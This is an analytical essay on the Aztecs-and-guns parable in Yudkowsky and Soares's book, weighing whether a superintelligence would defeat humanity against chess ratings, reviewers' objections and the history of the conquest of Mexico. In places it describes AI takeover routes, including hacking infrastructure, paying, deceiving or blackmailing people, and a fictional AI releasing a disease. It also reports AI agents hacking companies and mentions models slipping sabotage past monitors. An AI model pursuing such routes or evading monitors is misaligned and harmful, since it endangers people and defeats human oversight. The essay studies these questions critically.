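# The Aztecs-and-conquistadors analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

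## What is the Aztec parable, and what is it for?

The Aztec parable is a short story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence. In the story, a group of Aztecs awaits Spanish invaders, sure of winning because none of them knows that guns exist. It appears in the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a far more intelligent machine, probably to something nobody had thought to guard against.

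Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book went on sale on 16 September 2025. They argue that companies "grow" AI systems by training them, without understanding what forms inside, and that these systems will end up with goals nobody chose. In their view, a capable enough system would kill people in pursuit of those goals, even if it hated no one. If any group builds a superintelligence by such methods, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They want an international ban on trying to build one.

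Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a machine mind much more capable than any human at almost every task of predicting and steering events. Predicting is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular result. The full definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes, exempts tasks that leave little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses. The definition covers only ability, so a machine could meet it without being conscious and without thinking in anything like a human way.

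Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", closes the first of the book's three parts. In the two chapters before it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not reliably produce the goals the trainers had in mind, and that an AI with strange goals would have no reason to keep people around. They compare human flourishing, from such an AI's point of view, to making sure that a house always contains a prime number of stones. All of that could be true of a machine too weak to matter, so in Chapter 6 they argue that the AI would win if its goals and ours collided. The second part of the book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which kills off humanity with an engineered disease. In a coda to that story, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write, "The only part of our story that is a real prediction is the ending".

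### The parable

The parable has little plot. James Ball's review for The Spectator, *The end is nigh* (2025), summarizes it in one sentence, in which the Aztecs confidently await the Spaniards, unaware of guns. Yudkowsky told a longer version on Chris Williamson's podcast Modern Wisdom, in the 25 October 2025 episode *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. A LessWrong user posted passages from that version in *foyle's Shortform*. An AI extracted them from the transcript of a spoken conversation, so their wording can't be assumed to match the book's.

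The spoken version has no named characters, and each speaker is just "somebody." An Aztec on the coast sees a ship approaching, bigger than any his people could build, and somebody asks whether they should be worried. A sceptic replies that only so many people fit on a ship like that, and "Our warriors are strong. We can take them." Somebody else points out that the Aztecs could not have built that ship, and wonders whether the strangers have also improved their weapons. The worry is that they might have "magic sticks" that make a noise when pointed at you, and then you fall over. The sceptic asks where this idea comes from and says, "I don't know how to make a magic stick like that."

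The posted passage breaks off with the sceptic unanswered, and Yudkowsky then turns to a companion case in which people in 1825 face a portal to 2025. Ball noticed that sceptics in the book's parables repeatedly scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before they die horribly.

The sceptic is right that a ship holds a limited number of men, and that numbers matter a great deal in a fight with clubs and arrows. His mistake is to assume that the weapons he knows about are the only ones. The worried side's only evidence is the ship. Its builders know things the Aztecs don't, and it would be odd if they knew only about ships. But nothing about a ship suggests sticks that kill at a distance. The worried character guesses this correctly because Yudkowsky, who made up the conversation, knows about guns. If the character had guessed poisonous smoke instead, the guess would have been wrong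 but the worry just as well founded. The worried side therefore doesn't need to describe the weapon, as the sceptic demands. Yudkowsky wants to break the same habit in people who ask exactly how an AI would kill them.

Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares state the moral directly, outside the story. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would come at humanity with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", technology we had not understood "was allowed by the rules". They say this is what has usually happened when groups at different technological levels meet, and conclude, "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns."

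"The rules" here are the laws of nature. A gun breaks none of them, but it relies on some that the Aztecs had not learned to use. The remark about what has usually happened is a generalisation about history, and an invented conversation on a beach cannot support it. Whether guns even decided the conquest of Mexico is a question for historians.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity than they are about how it would do so. They consider the first "a very easy call", their term for a prediction one can make with confidence, and the second "a hard call". The parable is meant to get readers used to holding both views at once.

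### The rest of "We'd Lose"

The book's online resource page for *We'd Lose* lists four questions that the printed chapter deals with, one of which is how an AI could beat humanity in a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several technological ideas without committing to any, and all of them struck Quirk as fantastical. Quirk recognises the difficulty they face, because only one route has to succeed, but a reader can easily get stuck on one implausible example and lose sight of the general claim. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) mentions more ordinary methods. An AI could hack the systems that run critical infrastructure to gain leverage over people, and later take control of complex machinery and robots. Mowshowitz, who thinks the book's thesis is probably true, writes that a superintelligence would achieve its goals even if all unheard-of technology were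 ruled out. This is a stronger claim than the parable needs, since it implies that the Aztecs would lose even to invaders whose weapons they recognised.

Yudkowsky and Soares also address how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. They reply that it is no more stuck there "than you're 'stuck inside a brain.'" A brain acts on the world by sending signals to muscles, and an AI can send signals to anything on a network, including people. Most simply, an AI with money can pay people to do physical work, and they need not know who their employer is. It might also persuade people to help, or steal their secrets and blackmail them.

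To show that an AI could get money, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the real case of Truth Terminal, a language model with its own account on X. It asked its audience for funds to hire a server, and the donations grew into a cryptocurrency holding of more than $50 million. Mowshowitz puts the holding at $51 million and the account's following at 250,000. He calls the sum nominal, since a large holding of a thinly traded coin rarely sells at its quoted price. The case shows that people will knowingly give money to an AI that asks for it. However, those donors gave openly to something that amused them, which is quite different from an AI secretly paying people to work for it.

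Another objection is that all this is impossible science fiction, because even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it cannot, but they dispute what those laws rule out. Mowshowitz describes their response as a kind of quiz show called "could a superintelligence do that?" Several of the feats that sound absurd already happen in nature. Grass is a solar-powered device that makes copies of itself, and a tree builds most of its solid mass out of carbon taken from the air. If evolution could produce such machinery, the laws of physics allow an engineer to build it on purpose, though the example leaves open how hard the engineering would be.

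Their second reply cites a prediction Yudkowsky was making by 2006. He said a superintelligence could work out how certain carefully chosen proteins fold, meaning what shape each takes given its chemical sequence. Many people told him this was crazy; Mowshowitz remembers both the prediction and the reaction. Google DeepMind later solved far more of the problem than Yudkowsky had claimed, using a system nowhere near superintelligence. This is only one prediction, and Yudkowsky himself chose to cite it. Still, it is a clear example of informed people assuming something can't be done because they can't see how, as the sceptic on the beach does.

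In a line that SuperSummary quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the less well people understand some part of reality, the more they should expect a smarter mind to achieve results there that baffle them even in hindsight. Mechanics is an unlikely source of such surprises, since humans have studied it for centuries. Biology is a likelier one, and the human mind may be the likeliest of all. Dineen's course post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (2026) highlights the possibility that a superintelligence could learn enough about the mind to deceive it with illusions. This goes well beyond the parable. An Aztec who saw a gun fired would soon realise that the stick had killed someone, but a person whose judgement had been tampered with might never notice the weapon.

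Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence might not need many years to build up a decisive lead, and much of their reasoning rests on speed of thought, which they introduce in the first chapter. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, they write, people would look like statues that speak about one word an hour. This fits ordinary speech, which runs at roughly 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour. At that rate, a calendar week holds about 190 years of thinking. Danyl McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, his review for the New Zealand Listener, traces the idea to hardware. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire a few hundred times at best, and he estimates that a week for us would be a century for the machine. Switching speed is not the same as thinking speed, since a computer may need an enormous number of switches for one thought, and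 faster thinking can't speed up some experiments. Even so, the Aztecs faced an opponent whose abilities were fixed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind one that could go through its own industrial revolution while the defenders were still deciding how to respond.

### Reviewers on the storytelling

Few reviewers liked the parables as fiction. Ball thought they had the verve and depth of "a school play about road safety". Grace Byron, in a Washington Post review that the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran in shortened form as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, wrote that they "sometimes read like gibberish, talking both down and up to the reader", and gave the Aztec warriors as one example. Quirk called the parables goofy and sometimes cringey.

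Ball's remark about the doomed sceptics raises a substantive objection, because whoever writes a parable also decides how it ends. It would be just as easy to write one in which the ship carries a few lost fishermen and the alarmist looks silly. A reader who comes away more worried because the scoffers died is responding to a choice the writers made. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same objection to the whole book. They say that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and that they found it hard to reply to something that is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument".

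Yet two of the reviewers who disliked the style thought this argument worked. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and the parables needlessly self-referential, but it also calls the parables often effective and praises the book for explaining why nobody can predict how a superintelligent AI would kill us. It quotes the passage about Aztecs and guns as an example. Quirk rated "We'd Lose" among the strong chapters and could not think of a better way to make its case. It persuaded him that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He was much less sure that it would choose to, but a chapter on capability shouldn't be expected to settle that.

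The usual defence of the parables is that professional reviewers are the wrong audience for them. A self-described lay reader from rural Spain makes this argument in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, posted on LessWrong. He writes that the parables give newcomers something concrete to picture before the explanation starts, and that the hostile reviews "miss the point, or rather, the intended audience", since Yudkowsky and Soares direct anyone who wants objections and technical detail to material online. Stephen Fry says much the same in a blurb for the book's British edition, though publishers only print favourable blurbs.

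Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, accepts that the book was written for people new to the subject but still finds it full of examples that "don't quite make sense", and writing for beginners doesn't excuse that. Even the Spanish reader, who came away with a clearer idea of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, said he was not persuaded, partly because so much of the case rests on parables, analogy and intuition.

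## How can defeat be predictable when the method is not?

Without the Aztec analogy, the argument of "We'd Lose" rests on the difference between an easy call and a hard call. *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026) recounts Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can trace the path of each molecule. "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints," Yudkowsky and Soares write of AI. They also consider it an easy call that someone will eventually build a machine if the laws of physics allow it, but a hard call when.

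Their other example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. As AI Frontiers explains, we can be sure that Stockfish will beat any human player without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can likewise predict that a superintelligence would defeat us without knowing its strategy.

These predictions are easy for different reasons. The ice melts because a vast number of random collisions average out, without anything aiming for that result. A chess engine such as Stockfish wins because it picks each move for its tendency to lead to a win. If its opponent blocks one plan, it will find another and still win. Chess is therefore the closer comparison for a mind that pursues goals. A well-tested theory of heat supports the first prediction, and an enormous record of games supports the second. Neither exists for superintelligence, which is why Yudkowsky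 and Soares have to argue from comparisons.

### The chess case in numbers

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's average result per game should be:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

If two players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a 400-point lead, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.91. With an 800-point lead, the power of ten is 10^(-2), or 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, that player should score about 99 points, perhaps from 98 wins and two draws.

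The formula uses only the two players' ratings, so you can get a confident forecast without knowing any openings or tactics, or even how a knight moves. But the forecast never reaches certainty, however large the lead. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 1,200 points gives 0.999.

If you could predict every move the engine would make, you could match it by playing the move it would choose in your position. So if you are much weaker than the engine, there must be some moves you can't foresee, including some of the ones that beat you. You may still guess many of the others, such as an obvious recapture.

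Yudkowsky made this argument in blog posts in October 2008, using the former world champion Garry Kasparov instead of the engine. He also asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is the better player if you have no idea what Kasparov will do. He answered that it means expecting the game to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

### Weapons from the future

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an example about future weapons. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes their comparison of a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" taking on a present-day army with all its firepower.

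Unlike the Aztecs of the parable, these horsemen know about guns. An intelligent officer of 1825 who knew his profession well could have imagined guns that fired faster and further, but hardly a missile steered by radio. Michael Faraday did not discover electromagnetic induction until 1831, and Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the 1880s.

Yudkowsky had used a wider gap in a March 2023 TIME article, where he compared humanity's position to the 11th century trying to fight the 21st, and also to a ten-year-old playing Stockfish at chess. In another of his older examples, someone sends the plans for an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen manage to build it but are astonished when cold air comes out, because they don't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

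The air conditioner is a more extreme example than chess. A beaten chess player can replay the game and find the decisive move, because both sides knew the rules. The medieval craftsmen have the complete plans and still can't say what the machine will do. If a superintelligence knew laws of nature or facts about human biology that we don't, we might watch it work and still not see the danger.

In these examples, however, the stronger side already has its technology. People in 1825 were as clever as people are now, and the modern army would beat them because it has two centuries of accumulated science and industry behind it. A clever mind would need someone to do the research and build the factories before it had that kind of army. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was careful about this on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said a superintelligence could develop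 technologies we would struggle to imagine, which would "in principle, probably" give it a decisive advantage. The host overstated the case by saying that a group with swords will always lose to a group with guns. At Isandlwana in 1879, a Zulu army that fought mostly with spears destroyed a British force armed with modern rifles, though the Zulus had far greater numbers and lost the war.

### Four premises and two conclusions

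Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises". For the claim that the stronger side will win, four seem to be enough:

1. One side has a large capability gap over the other.
2. The gap lies in the abilities that decide the contest.
3. The contest leaves room for skill to matter.
4. The stronger side wants to win.

Readers can draw two conclusions from the Aztec parable. The weaker one is that being unable to name the enemy's weapon is no evidence of safety, and the stronger one is that we would lose.

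The parable directly supports the weak conclusion, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a stranger could defeat you. If he could, you would fail to name his method 95 times in 100, because he knows things that you don't. If he couldn't, you would fail 99 times in 100, because there is almost nothing to name. So when you try and fail, your estimate of the danger should fall only to 49 per cent. The same failure would be much stronger evidence against an opponent who knew only what you know. If you would spot such an opponent's winning method half the time when he had one, failing to spot any should bring your estimate down to 34 per cent. The Aztec sceptic reasons as if he were in the second situation, when he should have inferred from the ship that he might be in the first.

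The analogy counters a common reaction to the book. Johnson writes that vagueness about how we would die "comes across as a weak argument", because we usually want specifics before we believe something. Wanting specifics is reasonable for most claims, but it misleads us when the claim is about an opponent who knows more than we do. This doesn't show that there is any danger, though, because being unable to name a weapon isn't evidence that one exists.

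The strong conclusion needs all four premises, and Yudkowsky stipulates them in the parable. He decided that the strangers had guns, that guns would settle the matter and that the strangers had come to fight. In real life each of these needs its own evidence, and here the demand for a method has some merit. Millions of games have shown that chess leaves plenty of room for skill, but there is no such record for taking over the world from inside a computer. A believable account of how a takeover might go is therefore one of the few ways to show that skill could achieve it. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that people who predict extinction devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". That objection is fair if the question is whether the contest is winnable at all.

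Other arguments reach the strong conclusion without relying on surprise. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, because it could copy itself almost at once and work without breaks. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar case in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AIs no cleverer than people could win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in population and resources, which would not require them to invent an unimaginable weapon.

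### Trying the premises on other contests

Noughts and crosses is the simplest case in which a large gap in intelligence gives no advantage. Two players who make no mistakes will always draw, so a child who has learned to play perfectly can draw against any superintelligence.

Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks the real world leaves much less room for superior skill than chess does. His main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI kills humanity in 2030. He argues that an AI would have to move huge amounts of material around the planet to build a civilisation of machines, and coordinate a worldwide attack without being caught preparing it. He says that likening physics to chess ignores "the friction of empirical reality". This is a good objection to the 2030 date. It is a weaker argument that skill wouldn't matter, since people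 differ greatly in how well they manage supply chains and secret operations. But friction does mean that an attacker would need a larger advantage in skill, and it gives defenders time to notice.

Even in chess, the result is no longer easy to predict if the engine starts without its queen. The Elo formula assumes that both players begin with the same pieces. One amateur who posted results against a computer beat it easily when it played without its queen. When it played without two bishops instead, each side won two games. When it gave up only a rook, which is usually counted as worth one pawn less than two bishops, the amateur lost about 20 games in a row. So a head start can cancel a huge gap in skill, but a slightly smaller one can be almost useless.

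How much of a head start is enough also depends on the stronger player's approach. An ordinary engine plans as if its opponent will always find the best reply, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position. Programmers have trained a version of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for games without its queen. It learned to play for human mistakes, and it often beats strong human players when the clock is short. Kraus writes more broadly that "intelligence is not the same as power". Humanity would begin a conflict with most of the resources, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the AI's advantage in intelligence is big enough to make up for them.

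People may be bad at judging how large a gap in skill is. Yudkowsky posted another chess parable about this on LessWrong in November 2025. Mr Humman, one of the better players in a smallish town, can't accept how much better than him other players can be. He meets Mr Assi, an international master, who struggles to find anything in his play to compliment. (The names stand for humans and for ASI, artificial superintelligence.) A woman called Tessa then takes up the arguments about AI openly. Many readers who agreed with the message found the story long and preachy, and one complained that it got details of chess wrong that a club player would know. Still, the Elo formula supports its main idea. You would score about one point in 100 games against an opponent rated 800 points higher and about one in 10,000 against an opponent rated 1,600 points higher, so after a dozen straight losses you couldn't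 tell which of them you were playing.

The board game Go provides evidence on both sides. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, notes that Go programs took only a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. After that, a top program's victory over an amateur seemed easy to predict. Then in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best programs in the world. With help from a second program that researchers had trained to search for KataGo's weaknesses, he exploited a blind spot in how it judged large groups of stones joined in a ring. KataGo was still better at the skills that decide normal games, but Pelrine's strategy produced abnormal ones.

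Mosquitoes are a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares. Humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and have good reason to want rid of them, since malaria alone kills around 600,000 people a year. Mosquitoes survive partly because they breed fast and live almost everywhere, which is hard to overcome even with greater intelligence, and partly because humans haven't wanted to eliminate them badly enough for long enough. In the 1950s Brazil wiped out the mosquito that carries yellow fever, but it came back after neighbouring countries failed to do the same. People would be easier to defeat than mosquitoes, because we take decades to raise a new generation and depend on farms and power stations that an enemy could easily locate. Still, the example shows that an intelligence gap alone doesn't guarantee victory, let alone extermination.

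The premise that the stronger side wants to win is trivially true in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares say Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps, regardless of what goes on inside it. Its programmers built it to do that, and the rules ensure that if it wins, you lose. Outside a board game, both sides can sometimes get most of what they want. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticisms Johnson summarises, suggests that an AI with no concern for people might still dislike risk, and might prefer a guaranteed share of resources to a gamble on taking everything. "We'd Lose" does not answer this, because it takes the AI's motives as given.

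### Could anything count against the argument?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their case immune to evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds AI to automate work, and published their essay on its website on 25 November 2025. They acknowledge at the start that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their obvious interest in the answer doesn't make them wrong.

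They ask for predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof. A theory that predicts nothing until the moment of disaster is "functionally unfalsifiable", they write. If friendly behaviour by today's chatbots is dismissed as evidence because it might be an act, they argue, one could equally suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They add that whenever new evidence has seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the pair have said that it fitted their theory all along.

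Nearly all of this concerns what an AI would want. Barnett and colleagues concede a surprising amount about who would win. They imagine generations of genetic engineering that end in people who "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily", and they predict this outcome without explaining how it would happen. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how the gap between AIs and humans would open. They think it would widen gradually, and that AIs would spend a long time in roughly the position of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. During that time people could find and fix problems.

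Defenders of the book replied in the comments when a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that we have good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, so its absence now proves little, and that it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying that there is no empirical evidence. This is partly fair, because a valid argument gives its conclusion whatever support its premises have. But the premises here are claims about the world, and logic alone can't establish them. Another commenter, who had heard Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts, also wanted more evidence from them.

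*One Year Closer*, a September 2026 post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, lists incidents from that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, hacked other companies and coordinated to acquire resources. These incidents are some evidence about AI motives, but not about who would win against a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, so the incidents should shift their view somewhat.

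Yudkowsky's 2008 answer about Kasparov is a better guide to what a test would look like. A belief about who is stronger implies a prediction about results, which in chess you can check by playing more games. Humanity can't play repeated games against a superintelligence, but researchers can set AI systems against weaker defenders in closed trials and repeat the trials with stronger and stronger attackers. For example, a strong model could try to slip sabotage past a weaker one that monitors it. If skill matters as much in such contests as it does in chess, the defenders' score should fall as the gap in ability grows. If their score held steady against much more capable attackers, that would be evidence against the strong conclusion.

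The weak conclusion can also be tested. Before each trial, the defenders could list every method of attack they can think of. If the winning method kept appearing on their lists even when the attackers were far more capable, then failing to think of a winning method would be better evidence of safety than the Aztec parable suggests.

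## Does the real conquest of Mexico support the lesson?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs facing guns as an example of what usually happens when peoples at different levels of technology meet. The conquest took about two years, and the Aztecs had seen the guns before most of the fighting began.

### The war of 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in spring 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannon and fewer than 20 horses. He was defying the governor of Cuba, who had sent him, and could expect execution if he went home a failure. In August he marched inland with around 300 of his men. The confederacy of Tlaxcala fought him for several days and then allied with him. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people and the home of the Mexica, who led what most books call the Aztec Empire. Their ruler, Moctezuma, received him as a guest.

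Cortés told the king of Spain that he arrested Moctezuma about a week later and ruled through him for months. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend doubts that a few hundred men who depended on their hosts for food could have done this. She dates the arrest to April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez had landed to seize Cortés and he had nothing left to lose. Cortés also had a legal reason to claim an earlier date. The king could annex only lands that came to him voluntarily or through a just war, and if Moctezuma had already submitted, his people's later resistance counted as treason.

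Cortés went to the coast, beat Narváez and took over his men. While he was away, the garrison he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and on the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled along the causeways. Townsend says between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans. The American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas* puts the loss at two thirds of Cortés's men. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala.

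Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed a great many people, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés persuaded or forced the towns around the lake to join him, while ships brought him men, horses and gunpowder. The siege began on 26 May 1521 and ended with the city's surrender on 13 August.

Nobody knows exactly how many people besieged the city, because the conquistadors exaggerated. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies, which makes the Spaniards between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of the force. Other figures roughly agree. Townsend quotes Cortés's muster of April 1521, which adds up to about 900 men, and HistoryNet's account, first published in *Military History* in 2007, puts the Spaniards at no more than 1 per cent. About 99 of every 100 attackers therefore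 came from Mexico, whereas the threat in the parable is a shipload of strangers.

### What gave the Spaniards their advantage?

Guns mattered less in the conquest than the parable suggests. Matthew Restall argues this in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, in a passage quoted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). Guns were scarce and unwieldy, and they wouldn't fire if the powder got damp. A soldier who had one was lucky to fire a single shot before using it as a club.

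According to HistoryNet, Cortés had 15 harquebuses (early muskets) and 32 crossbows when he fought the Tlaxcalans. A harquebus took a minute and a half to load and a crossbow about a minute, so his men could fire at most ten gunshots and 32 bolts a minute, plus a few rounds from four light cannon. The Tlaxcalans had bows of their own, so much of the fire they faced came from a more powerful version of a weapon they already knew.

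Restall thinks the steel sword mattered more than guns, horses and war dogs combined. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, agrees about the sword but says he underrates guns and horses. Townsend considers horses extremely important, because three of them could turn a desperate fight into a rout, and she describes Spanish armour as nearly impervious. HistoryNet rates the armour lower, noting that few of the men could afford a full set and that many Spaniards later switched to the quilted cotton their enemies wore. None of these writers thinks guns alone won the war.

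Equipment doesn't explain how 300 men survived Tlaxcala. By HistoryNet's account, they were nearly wiped out. Within days 50 were dead and most of the others were wounded. Their porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. The Tlaxcalans could have finished them off by surrounding the camp, but they had political reasons not to. The Mexica had been encircling Tlaxcala for decades, and Spanish weapons could break open an enemy line for thousands of Tlaxcalan soldiers to pour through. One of Tlaxcala's rulers also stood to gain if the attack failed, because a rival's son commanded it. HistoryNet calls the conquest "a Tlaxcaltec victory for which the Spaniards took credit."

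Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been defeated without allies, but she argues that Spanish technology kept those allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. During the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies withdrew. According to Cortés, they came back just after another ship had arrived with powder and crossbows. Townsend thinks the ships mattered more than any weapon because they could bring reinforcements indefinitely. In the parable, the ship is only a clue to what else the strangers might have invented, but if Townsend is right, the ship itself was the main threat.

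Even the most impressive Spanish weapon of the siege, the 13 brigantines Cortés needed as warships on the lake, was largely Indigenous work. According to Kristian Fabian's *Masters of the Land* (2024), Indigenous workers felled and trimmed the timber in Tlaxcala, and a caravan of about 30,000 people carried it some 60 miles to the shipyard. About 40,000 people then spent seven weeks digging a canal more than a mile and a half long to float the ships to the lake. (Early chroniclers wrote 400,000, which modern historians think is inflated.) Fabian credits the workers' knowledge of local forests and water as well as their labour.

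Restall names disease, native disunity and steel as the main causes of Spanish success, and thinks Cortés would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Townsend gives disease less weight because it also weakened Cortés's allies. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* repeats an estimate that smallpox killed 40 per cent of Mexico's population in a year, though any such figure is rough. Smallpox is the closest match in this history to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of defeat by something the losers had not thought possible, since the Mexica had never met the disease and had no defence against it. But the Spaniards didn't plan the epidemic or know how the disease worked, so it was bad luck that nobody foresaw, not the work of an enemy who had thought of something the Mexica couldn't.

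### What did the Mexica do about the weapons?

Moctezuma took the Spaniards seriously, unlike the sceptic on the beach. By Townsend's account, he had the coast watched after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, and when Cortés landed he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. Messengers then reported on every stage of the march inland. Moctezuma also asked priests and sages who the strangers were. According to a Spanish friar who wrote decades later, only one man told him anything useful, which was that the first visitors had come to scout a route and others would follow. That man is the closest figure in the sources to the parable's worried Aztec. The story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods dates from a generation after the war, and Townsend finds little evidence for it.

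Once the fighting started, the Mexica studied the Spanish weapons and changed how they fought. The best evidence is the *Florentine Codex*, which Indigenous scholars compiled in their own language under a Spanish friar's direction, partly from interviews with old men who had probably fought as young warriors. In James Lockhart's translation, Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 30*, the warriors watch how the guns and crossbow bolts hit, then zigzag instead of advancing in straight lines, and throw themselves flat when they see a cannon about to fire. In Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 38*, some Spaniards disguise themselves in local dress, and the warriors search for them by checking where a bolt came from.

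Townsend adds that the Mexica made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, used captured lances against the Spaniards and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. When they captured a cannon they had no ammunition for, they sank it in the lake so the Spaniards couldn't recover it. An encyclopedia entry on the *Battle of Colhuacatonco* also lists night raids, sharpened stakes on the lake bed and hidden gaps in the causeways. The Mexica weren't easily awed. When Cortés's men built a catapult, it dropped its stone almost straight down, and the *Codex* describes the Spaniards jabbing their fingers in one another's faces as they argued about it.

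The Mexica did all this and still lost, so surprise at guns explains little of the result. A defender of the book could reply that this makes the story more worrying, because understanding the weapons' effects didn't save the Mexica. They could dodge gunfire, but they couldn't learn to make gunpowder or steel during a siege. That is a good reply, and it supports the claim that the side with much weaker technology loses, but it doesn't support the parable's point that the danger lies in weapons the losers couldn't imagine.

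### Could an observer in 1519 have called the outcome?

The answer depends on whether the bet was on Cortés or on Spain. Anyone who saw Cortés's camp in Tlaxcala in September 1519 would have had good reason to bet against him. Ross Hassig, a historian of Aztec warfare, describes how Tlaxcala's rulers told their general, Xicotencatl, to stop fighting. He refused, and they repeated the order four times before telling his army not to obey him. After the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, Xicotencatl urged the rulers not to take them back, and they overruled him again. If either argument had gone the other way, few people today would know Cortés's name. Restall quotes the historian Inga Clendinnen, who wrote that both sides knew the war was "a close-run thing".

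Townsend accepts that the Spaniards came close to disaster more than once, but she calls the conquest inevitable because if Cortés had failed, another expedition would soon have followed. Her evidence is that Europeans kept winning against large numbers elsewhere in the Americas. One of her examples is weaker than it looks, because although Hernando de Soto won a battle in Alabama in 1540, he died on the Mississippi two years later, and his surviving men left for Mexico without founding a colony. Townsend's argument is also about the long run, since the American Historical Association notes that the Spaniards needed the rest of the century to conquer what became New Spain.

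Even if she is right, the outcome was easy to predict only for someone who knew enough about Europe to know how many ships could follow and how quickly printed reports of new lands were attracting more adventurers. Moctezuma had no way to find that out. By 1520 he had watched the Spaniards at close quarters, and one account has him telling his people, "we are not their match". He was a prisoner in irons at the time, but Townsend thinks he may have meant it. The worried Aztec in the parable has only one ship as evidence, and he could not have known from it that his side would lose.

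### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

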